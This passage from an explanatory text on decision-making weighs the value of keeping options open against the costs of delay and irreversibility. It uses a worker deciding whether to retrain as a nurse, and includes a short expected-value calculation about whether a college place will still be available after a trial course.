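which is less than the 5 the worker could average by retraining or staying. A misleading trial can be worse than none.

Making the trial longer and more realistic helps, but it requires more time and money and starts to become the commitment itself. Two years on the wards may also change the standards by which a worker wanted to judge nursing. And some benefits, as in marriage, appear only when people stop keeping their options open.

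Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. The worker who stays at the desk until 40 can't get back the six years they could have spent nursing. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about climate policy, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered and acting late may allow permanent warming. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that delay can gradually reduce the benefits of an action or remove the chance to take it.

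For the worker, the moment might be a place at the college. Go back to a course that reveals the truth, and let k be the chance that the college still has a place when it ends. A suited worker who finds no place left has to stay and scores 4. The course is then worth

4 + 4pk

on average, which beats staying only if pk is greater than 1/4. With p at 3/8, k has to be above two thirds. If the college expects to fill its places before then, the worker would do better to decide now, or to pay a deposit that holds the place.
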